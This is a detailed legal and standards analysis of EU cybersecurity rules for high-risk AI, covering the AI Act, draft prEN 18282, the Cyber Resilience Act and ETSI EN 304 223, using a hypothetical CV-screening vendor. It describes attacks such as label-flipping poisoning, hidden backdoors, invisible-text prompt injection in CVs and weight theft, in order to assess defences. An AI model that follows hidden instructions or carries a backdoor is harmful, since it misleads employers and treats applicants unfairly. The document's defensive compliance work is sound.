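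Article 10 sets requirements for data quality, though it is easily mistaken for a rule on data security. It covers the origin, labelling and cleaning of data, and it requires data sets to be representative and as free of errors as possible. Protecting data against tampering is a separate task from ensuring its quality, and a provider can do one well and the other badly.

Suppose that the contractor mislabels 2% of the vendor's 200,000 applications by mistake, or 4,000 in total, and that an attacker flips the labels of 200 others. If the vendor checks a random sample of 1,000, it will find on average 20 honest errors and one planted one, and it will have no particular reason to notice that one was planted. It corrects all 21 and reports an error rate of about 2%. The check would miss a clean-label attack entirely. A record of who changed which labels, and when, would be more useful here than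 a larger sample, but Article 10 doesn't require one.

The Act sets access rules for a small category of data. Providers may exceptionally process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias, but they must strictly control access to it and document who has access. The July 2026 amendment moved this rule from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. A vendor that uses applicants' ethnicity to test for discrimination must therefore protect those records, but the Act sets no similar condition for the rest of its training data.

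The GDPR narrows this gap only where the training data are personal. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training text for data protection officers, treats the GDPR's security duty and the AI Act's Article 15 as coexisting obligations.

**Documentation.** Article 11 requires a technical file with the contents listed in Annex IV, and on paper the annex reaches further into the pipeline than any other part of the Act's high-risk rules. The provider must describe the following, among other things:

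- pretrained systems and tools from third parties, and how it used or modified them;
- where the training data came from, and how it labelled and cleaned them;
- the computing resources it used for development, training and testing;
- how the system interacts with outside hardware and software;
- its tests, with dated and signed reports;
- the cybersecurity measures it has put in place.

Most of these entries only require a description. A vendor could state how many processors it rented for training without saying who could log in to them. The cybersecurity entry doesn't specify a structure, so one paragraph about encryption might seem to satisfy it. Small and medium-sized companies may also supply the whole file in a simplified form, which the Commission has to design.

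The file is still useful to an assessor because it contains an inventory that the provider had to make. If the inventory lists a third-party tool that the description of security measures doesn't mention, the assessor has found a gap without inspecting any machines.

**Logs.** Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify dangerous situations or substantial modifications, monitor the system after launch, and let the deployer oversee its operation. The Act sets a minimum list of what to record only for certain biometric systems. A hiring tool could log the time and score of each ranking but not the account that requested it, which would make it hard for the operator to notice someone stealing the model through queries spread over hundreds of accounts.

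Article 12 concerns logging of the system's functioning, so it doesn't cover logins to the training cluster. It also doesn't require anyone to protect the logs from alteration. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but a well-hidden backdoor could easily stay unnoticed for longer.

**Quality management.** Article 17 requires a provider to have written policies and procedures on thirteen subjects, in proportion to its size. None of the thirteen is cybersecurity. The closest is data management, which includes storage and labelling. Resource management includes "security-of-supply related measures", but that normally means keeping access to something, such as computing capacity, rather than checking whether the supplier has been hacked.

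Article 17 also requires procedures for reporting serious incidents, which the Act defines by the harm they lead to, such as a death, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations or serious damage to property. An intrusion that the vendor catches before it leads to such harm would usually not qualify.

A more useful rule for security requires the provider to write down how it will meet any technical requirement that the harmonised standards don't fully cover. No harmonised standard for AI cybersecurity exists yet, so a provider preparing now needs its own plan for meeting Article 15. The rule doesn't specify what the plan must protect, so the provider has to refer to Article 15 for that.

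### What recital 76 adds

An EU law opens with recitals, which explain the reasons for its provisions. The AI Act Explorer's *Recital 76*, on cybersecurity, goes further than Article 15. It says that attackers can target training data and trained models, or exploit weaknesses in a system's digital assets or "the underlying ICT infrastructure". Providers should therefore take suitable measures, also considering this infrastructure "as appropriate". The recital also describes attackers as compromising a system's security properties, and this description would naturally include stealing the weights.

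Recitals do not bind by themselves, as Nolte and colleagues point out, so no authority could fine the vendor for breaching recital 76. The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret unclear provisions but has long refused to let them override the wording of an article.

It could, however, use the recital to interpret Article 15, which does not define "cybersecurity". The word can easily include the protection of servers. This reading is fairly convincing for the machines that run the screening service. It is weaker for the training cluster, because infrastructure that "underlies" a system is most naturally the infrastructure it runs on, and the vendor may have given up the training machines months before an employer uses the service. An assessor who wants the cluster in scope should cite the recital but rely more on the duty to *develop* the system securely.

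### Judging the system or judging its parts

If the object of Article 15 is the whole system, it has to be settled how much a weak part matters. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report by its science service, the Joint Research Centre, offers four guiding principles:

- The Act focuses on AI systems. Models are essential parts of them but are not systems on their own, and the cybersecurity requirement applies to the system as a whole, "not directly to its internal components".
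- Compliance requires a security risk assessment that takes account of the system's design.
- Providers need a continuous approach that combines established cybersecurity practice with controls specific to AI.
- The available techniques for securing models have limits. A system with a vulnerable model can still comply if other measures effectively reduce the risk.

The last principle has the largest practical effect. Suppose the screening model reliably follows instructions hidden in invisible text, and further training doesn't fix this. The vendor can convert each CV to an image and read the text back from that, so the invisible text never reaches the model. It can also compare the model's ranking with a simpler one based on listed qualifications, and have a person review large differences. The model still has the flaw, but the attack no longer works on the system. Under the Joint Research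 Centre's approach, an assessor who tested only the model would wrongly fail this product, and could wrongly pass one that had a robust model but an unprotected database.

The Joint Research Centre warns that compensating measures may not always be enough, and that compliance "may not be feasible" for some high-risk systems using emerging AI technologies. A provider in that position can't lawfully sell the system as a high-risk product.

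The report also has limited authority because it is guidance and analyses the Commission's original proposal, which lawmakers later changed. The proposal listed data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. Lawmakers later added model poisoning, confidentiality attacks and the references to detecting, responding to and resolving attacks. The final list is therefore more specific about parts of the pipeline than the text the Joint Research Centre interpreted, but the duty still applies to the system.

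Nolte and colleagues put more weight on the components and argue that a provider must assess each one individually. This conflicts less with the Joint Research Centre's position than it seems to, because the Centre's own risk assessment also depends on examining the components to find out where the system is weak. The disagreement is about what follows when a component is found to be weak. If the provider can show that another measure compensates for the weakness, the Joint Research Centre's reading seems right, since Article 15 requires the *system* to be resilient. But the provider cannot show this without examining each component. In practice, this means collecting evidence on each component and judging the system as a whole.

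### Undefined terms, and accidents that look like attacks

Nolte and colleagues object, more basically, that providers can't tell what the Act demands. It defines dozens of terms, even "sandbox plan", but not "robustness" or "cybersecurity". Without these definitions, the boundary between paragraph 4, on robustness, and paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, is also uncertain.

Roughly, paragraph 4 deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies, and paragraph 5 with deliberate interference. The two can be technically identical. For example, the screening model might give too high a score to any CV with a certain unusual layout. One applicant uses the layout because it came with a free template, and another because a website recommended it for beating the software. The first case looks like a robustness problem and the second like an attack, but the files could be the same, and the vendor usually cannot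 tell which applicant had which motive. Even the second applicant was entitled to submit a CV, so it is debatable whether they were an "unauthorised third party".

The boundary matters because the two paragraphs use different words. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, while paragraph 5 requires them to be "resilient" against attacks. Paragraph 4 also expressly requires technical *and organisational* measures, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, a difference that Nolte and colleagues also note. A provider would still be unwise to assume that organisational measures against attacks are not required, because paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity without restricting the means. It would also be strange if the Act required such measures only against accidents, since training staff, removing the accounts of people who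 leave and having two people approve a change to the training data are among the better protections against deliberate tampering.

Paragraph 4 requires providers to deal with feedback loops, where biased outputs influence later inputs, in systems that "continue to learn" after launch. The screening firm retrains its model every quarter on hiring outcomes, which the model's own rankings help decide. If the model wrongly scores a group of applicants low, few of them are hired, and the next version is trained on little evidence that the scores were wrong. This is a feedback loop, but it is unclear whether a system retrained quarterly "continues to learn" under paragraph 4. If an attacker feeds false outcomes into the same process, that is data poisoning, which paragraph 5 covers. A sensible vendor would use one set of checks for both problems.

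The usual reply to these objections is that the Act was never meant to contain the detail. In slides for a webinar by the EU's cybersecurity agency, the Commission's AI Office (2025) presented the Act as product safety legislation that applies across sectors. EU product laws of this type state general requirements and leave the technical detail to standards. This arrangement makes sense because attacks change quickly. A statute that prescribed the best defences of 2021 would have been out of date before it applied, and it would probably not have mentioned prompt injection.

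A provider who has to comply in a year's time, though, does not yet have a complete answer. The draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, reached its enquiry stage only in May 2026, and its scope repeats the Article 15 list. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission's draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk, with guidance on the obligations to come later. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "other relevant performance metrics", but that provision does not mention cybersecurity. And no standard can settle a question of legal scope, such as whether the provider must secure the training cluster. A standard can include the cluster in its own requirements, but providers are free not to follow it.

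### The result for each component

In the table, "required" means that the text expressly imposes a duty, even one that applies only where appropriate. "Implied" means that a general duty can reasonably be read to cover the item. Almost all the required items are binding but have no checkable criterion. The exceptions mostly concern records: whether the technical file exists, whether someone signed the test reports, and whether the provider kept its logs for six months.

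| Component | Required | Implied | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and labels | Measures against poisoning of training data; data quality and governance; access controls for sensitive data used to detect bias | Protection of test data against tampering | A general duty to control and record who changes data |
| Pretrained models and third-party software | Measures against poisoned components used in training; a description of third-party systems and tools | Checks on pretrained models used without further training | A specific duty to check software libraries |
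| Training code and infrastructure | A description of the computing resources used | Security appropriate to the risk, from the duty to develop the system securely | Any mention of access to the cluster or of the integrity of training code |
| Trained model | Measures against adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws; testing against thresholds set in advance | Protection of the weights against replacement and, less clearly, against theft by break-in | A specific duty to restrict access to the weights |
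| Serving infrastructure and interfaces | Resilience of the system against outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance | Security of the servers, with support from recital 76 | Query limits and checks on accounts |
| Prompts, retrieval stores and connected tools | A description of how the system interacts with outside software | Measures against instructions hidden in inputs and retrieved documents | Limits on what tools may do; protection of prompts and stores against editing |
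| Monitoring, logs and retraining | Logging; retention for at least six months; measures against feedback loops in systems that continue to learn | Checks for poisoning in data used for retraining | Protection of logs against alteration; records of access to training systems |

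## Showing conformity in the EU: the draft cybersecurity standard and the Cyber Resilience Act

A provider of a high-risk system will have two main ways to get the authorities to presume that the system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirement. It can follow a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited for that requirement, or rely on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. In December 2026 neither is available. The cybersecurity standard is still a draft, and the relevant article of the Cyber Resilience Act applies only from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. That is nine days after the high-risk rules start to apply to Annex III systems, so a vendor that launches a hiring tool in the first week of December 2027 can't yet rely on the Act.

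### The late standard

According to European Parliament Research, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, for the AI Act standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline, the Commission updated its request in June 2025, and they then missed a second deadline. In the recitals to the July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council cite the late standards as one reason for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems.

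The planned cybersecurity standard is prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, the draft reached public enquiry, when national standards bodies collect comments and vote, on 7 May 2026. That stage was due on 27 August 2025. The entry lists no later stage and expects publication on 12 January 2027.

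A published standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it. The only precedent is EN 18286, the quality management standard. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and its citation in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 took effect three months later. If the cybersecurity standard is published in January and its citation also takes three months, providers could rely on it from about mid-April 2027, less than eight months before the Annex III rules apply. That timeline is optimistic given the record so far. The enquiry may also produce objections, and the Commission doesn't have to cite a standard that doesn't meet its request.

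Outsiders can see little of this work. The problem has reached the European Ombudsman, whose *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) was published on 27 November. Casarosa (2024), in *The risk of unreliable standards*, had already objected that CEN and CENELEC sit on the forum that advises the Commission on requests addressed to them, that the EU's cybersecurity agency has only an advisory role, and that nobody has to revise the standards by a set date as attacks change. These objections are stronger than Casarosa's claim that Article 15 covers only model training, since the article also lists adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, which target a finished model.

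### What the draft covers

The draft standard supports Article 15(5) of the AI Act and repeats its list of attacks. It applies to the whole life cycle of a high-risk AI system and, unlike Article 15(5), explicitly covers organisational as well as technical solutions.

According to its introduction, the draft deals "exclusively" with AI-specific security, while conventional security for the supporting infrastructure remains "applicable" but is "outside the scope". A provider that followed every clause could therefore gain a presumption of conformity for its defences against poisoning and evasion, but not for access control on its training cluster. The word "applicable" suggests that the drafters expect some other rule to protect the cluster. For a small vendor outside NIS2, the only such rule may be Article 15 itself, along with the GDPR if the cluster stores personal data.

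The contents list sets out an order of work:

- describe the system's circumstances, including its "cybersecurity-relevant assets" (clause 6);
- identify vulnerabilities, threats and the resulting risks (clauses 7 to 9);
- select measures (clause 10);
- test them (clause 11);
- document all of this (clause 12).

Clause 10 covers each of the five items on the Act's list under the same five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. An assessor could use the resulting grid of 25 boxes to find gaps. For instance, a vendor that can detect flipped labels but cannot restore a clean model has a gap under "resolve".

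The testing clause has separate headings for poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and combined attacks by a red team (testers who play the attacker). It also covers what testers should assume the attacker knows and which events in the life cycle trigger a test. If every retraining triggers a test, the screening vendor has to test four times a year.

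Annex D is a two-page list of AI-specific assets. It is normative, meaning it is part of the requirements, whereas the annex on organisational controls only makes recommendations. Whether the standard protects training code or retrieval stores may depend on this list. The free sample of the draft ends partway through the definitions, so only buyers can read Annex D, the requirements in clauses 5 to 12, and the annex that relates the standard to the AI Act's requirements.

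In the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the measures against the five listed items take up about eleven pages, while the clause on threats related to generative AI, including large language models, takes up less than one. So a provider whose product depends on prompts, retrieved documents and tools will probably find less guidance in the draft than one that trains a classifier.

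### Definitions wider than the Act's

Some attacks that are missing from the Act's list do come within the draft's definitions.

| Term | In the Act's list | In the draft | An attack this brings in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulation of the training data set | Also poisoning of data used in operation or retrieval | A planted document in a retrieval store |
| Model poisoning | Manipulation of pretrained components used in training | Also manipulation of the model's parameters, its architecture or the training process | The Dropout Attack; replacement of the finished weights |
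| Confidentiality attacks | Not defined | Extraction of training data, model parameters or system prompts; theft of the model, including by direct access | Copying the weights in a break-in |
| Model flaws | Not defined | Exploited weaknesses in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation | Abuse of a badly written system prompt |

These definitions would be an improvement for anyone who follows the standard, but they don't change the law. A provider that shows conformity another way can still rely on the Act's narrower wording.

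They also conflict with the draft's own scope. Suppose an intruder copies the screening model's weights from the vendor's storage. Under the draft, this is model theft, a type of confidentiality attack, so clause 10 should cover it. But the obvious defence is to restrict access to the storage, which is conventional security, and the draft excludes that. If an assessor reasonably asked for the access rules, the vendor could fairly answer that they are out of scope.

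The draft also contains two definitions of risk. One, from the AI Act, concerns harm. The other, "cybersecurity risk", is from the Cyber Resilience Act and concerns loss or disruption from an incident, with a note about harm to "an organization". A vendor that used only the second definition could rank the theft of its model above a poisoning attack that harms applicants. Clause 9 has a heading on linking work on the two kinds of risk, and an assessor should check that the vendor has done so.

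### The promise of objective criteria

According to its scope statement, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a "vulnerability-related goal". The Act has no comparable criteria. It requires measures to detect poisoning "where appropriate", and if a vendor checks a random sample of 1,000 labels, two competent assessors could disagree about whether that is enough.

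An objective criterion could settle the matter. A hypothetical one might require the provider to plant 200 flipped labels in a copy of the training data, run its usual checks, and find at least 150. The random sample would fail, since it would find only about one. A criterion like this would turn a binding but vague requirement into one an assessor can check. It would also fix a threshold that Article 9 lets the provider set.

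The draft may deliver less than this. In the German edition, the clause on acceptance criteria shares a single page with five other headings, so it can't contain detailed thresholds for every kind of attack, although clause 10 may contain some too. The draft also lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", as long as the provider justifies them in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible, because defences are much more mature for some kinds of system than for others. But if a provider can replace a criterion with a written justification, the assessor must again judge whether the justification is good enough.

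### What the quality management standard asks about security

CEN-CENELEC's publicity for EN 18286, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, could mislead a buyer because it lists cybersecurity among the subjects the standard addresses.

The October 2025 enquiry draft of EN 18286, described in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence*, requires the provider to have a documented strategy for meeting the AI Act's essential requirements. It lists these in seven groups, the last of which is "accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". The contents list has clauses on data management, the supply chain and changes to AI systems, where security may come up, but none on cybersecurity itself. If the final text kept this structure, an auditor can use EN 18286 to check that the screening vendor has planned how to meet Article 15, but not whether the plan would stop an attacker. A customer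 who receives an EN 18286 certificate should therefore still ask for the security tests.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), applies to "products with digital elements" that connect to a device or network. The definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems*, covers hardware and software products and their "remote data processing solutions", as well as components sold separately.

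Data processing counts as remote data processing only if the manufacturer designed the software or is responsible for its design, and the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives the example of a cloud service for managing a smart lock.

Cloud software sold on its own is generally not a product in this sense, and the law's recitals leave it to NIS2. Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers the screening vendor therefore depends on how the vendor delivers its service. If employers only visit a website, the Act probably doesn't apply, and the vendor can't use it to show compliance with Article 15. If they install a plug-in in their personnel software, the plug-in is a product, and the vendor's ranking software in the cloud counts as remote data processing because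 the plug-in can't rank anyone without it. A competitor that sends each CV to another company's model has a weaker case for counting that model as remote data processing, since it did not design the software that runs the model. The law also excludes medical devices and motor vehicles, which have their own security rules.

The Cyber Resilience Act has two sets of essential requirements for products within its scope. The first set applies to the product and includes secure default settings, access control, protection of the confidentiality and integrity of data, and no known exploitable vulnerabilities at the time of sale. The second requires the manufacturer to look for vulnerabilities, fix them without delay, test the product regularly, distribute security updates and have a policy for receiving vulnerability reports from outsiders.

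The manufacturer must also draw up a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of at least the components the product uses directly. This helps with third-party libraries, which the AI Act hardly mentions, and an assessor can easily check that the list exists. It is less useful for the rest of the supply chain. It would not include the vendor's training data, and it may not include the open-weight model, because the law defines software as computer code and weights are numbers.

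### The link to Article 15 and its limit

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act deems a high-risk AI system to comply with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act on three conditions. The product must meet the product requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer's processes must meet the vulnerability-handling requirements in the same act, and the EU declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. In the declaration, the manufacturer formally takes responsibility for the product's compliance. This presumption covers only cybersecurity, so the provider still has to show accuracy and robustness separately.

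The July 2026 amendment repeated this rule in a new Article 42(3) of the AI Act, which refers to the conditions in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act. According to Recital 19 of the amendment, the European Parliament and Council wanted to make the link between the two laws more visible without changing it.

The recital also provides that the system complies with Article 15 only "in so far as" the declaration of conformity, or part of it, covers the requirements. Neither Article 42(3) nor the conditions in Article 12 contain those words, so there are two ways to read the rule. If a declaration deals thoroughly with adversarial examples but never mentions poisoning, the recital's wording gives the provider the benefit for adversarial examples alone. On a strict reading of the articles, the provider gets no benefit at all, because the declaration has not demonstrated the level of protection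 that Article 15 requires.

The link therefore saves the provider from having to prove its conventional security twice, but little more. To write an adequate declaration, the provider must already be able to show that its measures against poisoning, evasion and other such attacks are good enough, and the missing AI standard is meant to provide a way to judge that. The standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are unlikely to fill the gap soon. The European Commission reports that the first came out on 18 November 2026 and that more than 30 others are in preparation. The first sets out generic principles for a wide range of products.

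### Poisoned data and the training cluster

Suppose the screening vendor sells the plug-in, and someone at the labelling contractor flips labels before training. The law's integrity requirement protects data that the product stores, transmits or processes against changes the user has not authorised. The 200,000 past applications are not in the product, and the employer that uses it has no control over them. A backdoor from the poisoning might count as an exploitable vulnerability, but the vendor only has to remove vulnerabilities it knows about, and it would not know about a well-hidden backdoor.

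The duty to assess risks is more promising. A manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks and use the results from planning and design through maintenance. A recital adds that for high-risk AI systems this assessment should consider AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning. Together with the condition about the declaration, this means a vendor cannot properly use this route while ignoring poisoned data. But no requirement specifies what the vendor must do about the contractor.

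The training cluster is a harder case. A simple test for remote data processing is whether the product still works when the machines are switched off. The plug-in stops ranking applicants if the serving machines are off, but if only the training cluster is off, it carries on with the current model, and the first noticeable effect is a late quarterly update. The cluster therefore seems to fall outside the definition. This reading is supported by another recital, under which the rules on remote data processing don't require measures to secure the manufacturer's network as a whole.

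An assessor can still rely on the manufacturer's duty to design, develop and *produce* a secure product, but this argument is about as uncertain as the similar one under Article 15. The answer would be different if the vendor advertised a plug-in that continually learns from each employer's decisions. Learning would then be one of the product's functions, and the vendor's software for it would be remote data processing.

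### What a provider can rely on now

The enquiry draft of EN 18286 lists four approaches that a provider can choose from or combine for each essential requirement: harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal, common specifications, other standards, and other technical specifications or solutions, including the provider's own.

No cited standard exists for cybersecurity. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing, and they also give a presumption of conformity. The recitals to the July 2026 amendment list them among the tools that were late. Casarosa considers them the less transparent option, because the Commission only has to consult the advisory forum before deciding what they contain. The AI Act also gives a presumption of conformity to systems certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme, to the extent that the certificate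 covers Article 15, but this won't help much until a scheme covers attacks such as poisoning.

The remaining options are other standards and the provider's own solutions. Both are lawful, but the provider has to show that they are sufficient. ETSI EN 304 223, a published European standard on AI security, is one of these other standards because it gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

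prEN 18282 is still a draft. Its cover page states that the text may change without notice and that nobody may refer to it as a European Standard, so a supplier that advertises compliance with "EN 18282" today is citing a standard that doesn't exist. The draft is still a reasonable outline for a compliance file. A supplier that uses it should record which version it followed and add a separate part on the conventional security of its training and serving machines, which the draft doesn't cover.

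The missing standard mostly means more writing for the screening vendor, which assesses its own compliance either way. It could affect some manufacturers of Annex I products more, because certain product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), the maker of a product containing a high-risk AI system can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering *all* of the AI Act's technical requirements for such systems. If there are still none for cybersecurity on 2 August 2028, a toy maker that would otherwise have checked its own product will have to pay an outside body to assess it.

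## Applying the ETSI and ISO standards component by component

In December 2025 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, a free 16-page standard with 72 numbered provisions. Several cover parts of the pipeline that the list of attacks in Article 15 of the AI Act leaves out, including the training machines, query limits and the permissions of connected tools. The ETSI standard is finished, unlike prEN 18282, which is still a draft.

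No law requires a firm to follow EN 304 223, so the standard is binding only through a contract or a similar commitment. A supplier may instead offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001. These certificates show that an organisation has a working system for managing security or AI, within a scope it chooses.

### From British guidelines to a European Standard

The standard began as British guidance. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidelines for secure AI development with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports that 19 international partners endorsed them. DSIT then based a voluntary code on the guidelines.

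DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* records 123 responses to the draft code, 80% of which supported the plan. The draft had 12 principles, and NCSC's slides, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, list a new one on disposing of AI systems among the changes that followed. DSIT submitted the code to ETSI, which published it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. ETSI adopted the European Standard on 8 December 2025 after consulting national standards bodies. The standard's definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code".

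The British code, the April 2025 specification and the European Standard are similar but not identical. In January 2026 the UK government had not yet updated its code to match the new standard, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. A contract should therefore name the document and its version.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standard of their own. This obligation does not apply to companies. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) promotes the standard as a way to support the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions, and the standard may well help a provider organise its work. But it gives no presumption of conformity, and its Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations.

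### Thirteen principles and three main roles

In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement that a firm must meet to conform, while "should" marks a recommendation that it can depart from and still conform. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only "should".

| Phase | Principle | Provisions | With a "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Staff awareness | 5 | 4 |
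| Design | 2. Designing for security | 9 | 8 |
| Design | 3. Threats and risks | 7 | 5 |
| Design | 4. Human responsibility | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 5. Assets | 7 | 6 |
| Development | 6. Infrastructure | 6 | 5 |
| Development | 7. Supply chain | 6 | 6 |
| Development | 8. Documentation | 6 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Testing | 6 | 2 |
| Deployment | 10. Communication with users | 5 | 4 |
| Maintenance | 11. Updates | 4 | 2 |
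| Maintenance | 12. Monitoring | 4 | 1 |
| End of life | 13. Disposal | 2 | 2 |

The requirements are concentrated in areas where conventional security practice is well established, such as infrastructure and suppliers. The provisions on testing and monitoring are mostly recommendations, although a firm would be most likely to notice a poisoned model during those activities. The phases are only a rough guide to when a provision applies. For example, limits on a public interface come under development, even though they matter mainly once the system is in service.

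Most of the duties fall on three roles. A Developer creates or adapts an AI model or system. A System Operator embeds or deploys one in its infrastructure, or maintains it. A Data Custodian controls the permissions for the data an AI system needs, and the integrity of that data. One company can have several roles. The screening vendor probably has all three, because it fine-tuned the model, hosts the service and decides who may use the applications.

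These roles don't correspond exactly to those in the AI Act. ETSI notes that a System Operator "can be" a deployer under the Act. But an employer whose recruiters only log in to the vendor's website is a deployer under the Act and arguably not a System Operator under the standard, because it has embedded nothing in its own infrastructure. Its recruiters are End-users, a fourth group with hardly any duties. A contract that requires "the System Operator" to keep logs should state which company that is.

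The labelling contractor could count as a Data Custodian while it holds the labels, because it then controls their integrity. That would be useful because few laws cover the contractor, but the contractor must first accept the standard in a contract. The cloud company doesn't clearly fit any of the roles, but the standard deals with it indirectly by recommending that customers' cloud contracts support compliance (5.2.2-6).

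Job applicants should belong to the fifth group, "Affected entities", but the standard defines these as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems, which would exclude an applicant whom the system rejects. This is probably a drafting mistake. It makes little practical difference, because the only provision that mentions the group recommends helping its members during and after a security incident (5.3.1-3).

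### Where "should" leaves a gap

Under Provision 5.1.3-1, Developers and System Operators *shall* examine the threats to their systems and manage the resulting risks. Their threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how) *should* cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. In model inversion, an attacker infers sensitive information about the training data from the model's outputs.

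Suppose the screening vendor's threat model covers stolen laptops, ransomware and leaked passwords, but not attacks on the training data. The vendor has analysed threats, so it can claim to meet the requirement. An assessor can record that the vendor didn't follow the recommendation, but cannot fail the vendor on this provision alone.

Provision 5.1.2-2 offers a way around this by requiring Developers and System Operators to ensure that AI systems are designed and implemented "to withstand adversarial AI attacks". The standard defines data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack, so the vendor's system has to withstand poisoning even though the vendor doesn't strictly have to include it in its threat model. An assessor can reasonably ask how a firm knows that its system withstands an attack the firm has never considered. This argument is weaker for attempts to extract training data, because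 the standard defines model inversion as a "privacy attack".

The duty to withstand attacks has no threshold, though. If testers try 100 adversarial CVs on the screening tool and three succeed, one assessor could fail the tool for those three while another passes it for withstanding the other 97. On the strictest reading, hardly any machine learning product would conform, since researchers have broken so many of the proposed defences. ETSI probably didn't intend that reading, because it accepts in provision 5.1.3-4 that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite controls. A customer who wants an enforceable duty should write a number into the contract, such as the maximum share of test attacks that may succeed.

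The standard also gives more weight to cost than the AI Act does. It requires System Operators to apply controls to the risks they find, based on considerations that include "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance" (5.1.3-1.3). A company could use this to justify leaving a risk to applicants untreated because the remedy is expensive. Article 15 doesn't mention cost, and the Act's concept of risk concerns harm to people, so a decision that conforms to the standard may still breach the Act.

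A Developer that can't resolve a threat must tell the System Operator, who must tell the End-users (5.1.3-2). A vendor whose model still follows instructions hidden in CVs would therefore have to warn recruiters. Including details of the possible impact and recommended actions is advised but not required.

### The provisions for each component

The table groups the most relevant provisions by component. The last column lists safeguards that no provision expressly mentions, although a general duty may cover some of them.

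| Component | Shall | Should | Not expressly mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and labels | Protect sensitive data, such as training or test data, against unauthorised access (5.2.1-4); check and sanitise data (5.2.1-4.1) | Cover poisoning in the threat model (5.1.3-1) | Approval of changes to labels |
| Pretrained models and third-party software | Assess the AI-specific risks of external components (5.1.2-4); re-run evaluations (5.2.3-3) | Ensure that outside providers follow the standard (5.1.2-7) | Tests for backdoors |
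| Training code and infrastructure | Identify access control measures (5.2.2-1); separate environments (5.2.2-3) | Have cloud contracts that support compliance (5.2.2-6) | Review of changes to training code |
| Trained model | Withstand adversarial attacks (5.1.2-2); protect confidential weights proportionately (5.2.1-4.2); test before release (5.2.5-1) | Check whether outputs allow reverse engineering (5.2.5-4); use independent testers (5.2.5-2.1) | A pass mark for any test |
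| Serving infrastructure and interfaces | Control attacks through external APIs (5.2.2-2); have incident and recovery plans (5.2.2-5) | Be able to restore a known good state (5.2.1-3.1) | Checks on who opens accounts |
| Prompts, retrieval stores and connected tools | Limit the system's permissions (5.1.2-6); keep an audit trail that includes prompts (5.1.2-3) | Log changes to system prompts (5.2.4-3) | Prompt injection; retrieval stores |
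| Monitoring, logs and retraining | Log system and user actions (5.4.2-1); repeat data checks when revising the model (5.2.1-4.1) | Analyse logs (5.4.2-2); re-test after major updates (5.4.1-2) | How long to keep logs; protection of logs against alteration |

### Training data and the training cluster

Unlike Article 15, Provision 5.2.2-1 names "training and processing pipelines", so an assessor can easily argue that the training cluster is in scope. But the provision only requires Developers and System Operators to *evaluate* their access control frameworks and *identify* appropriate measures. Under a literal reading, the vendor could meet it by writing a memo that recommends two-step login for the cluster, even if the vendor never switched it on.

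Provision 5.2.1-2 can close that gap. It requires firms to have processes and tools to track, authenticate, version and secure their assets. The standard doesn't define "asset", but 5.2.1-1 requires a comprehensive inventory of assets, including how they depend on each other, so it makes sense to read the inventory first. If it lists the cluster and the training scripts, the vendor has to secure them. If it omits them, it isn't comprehensive, and the assessor can report that instead.

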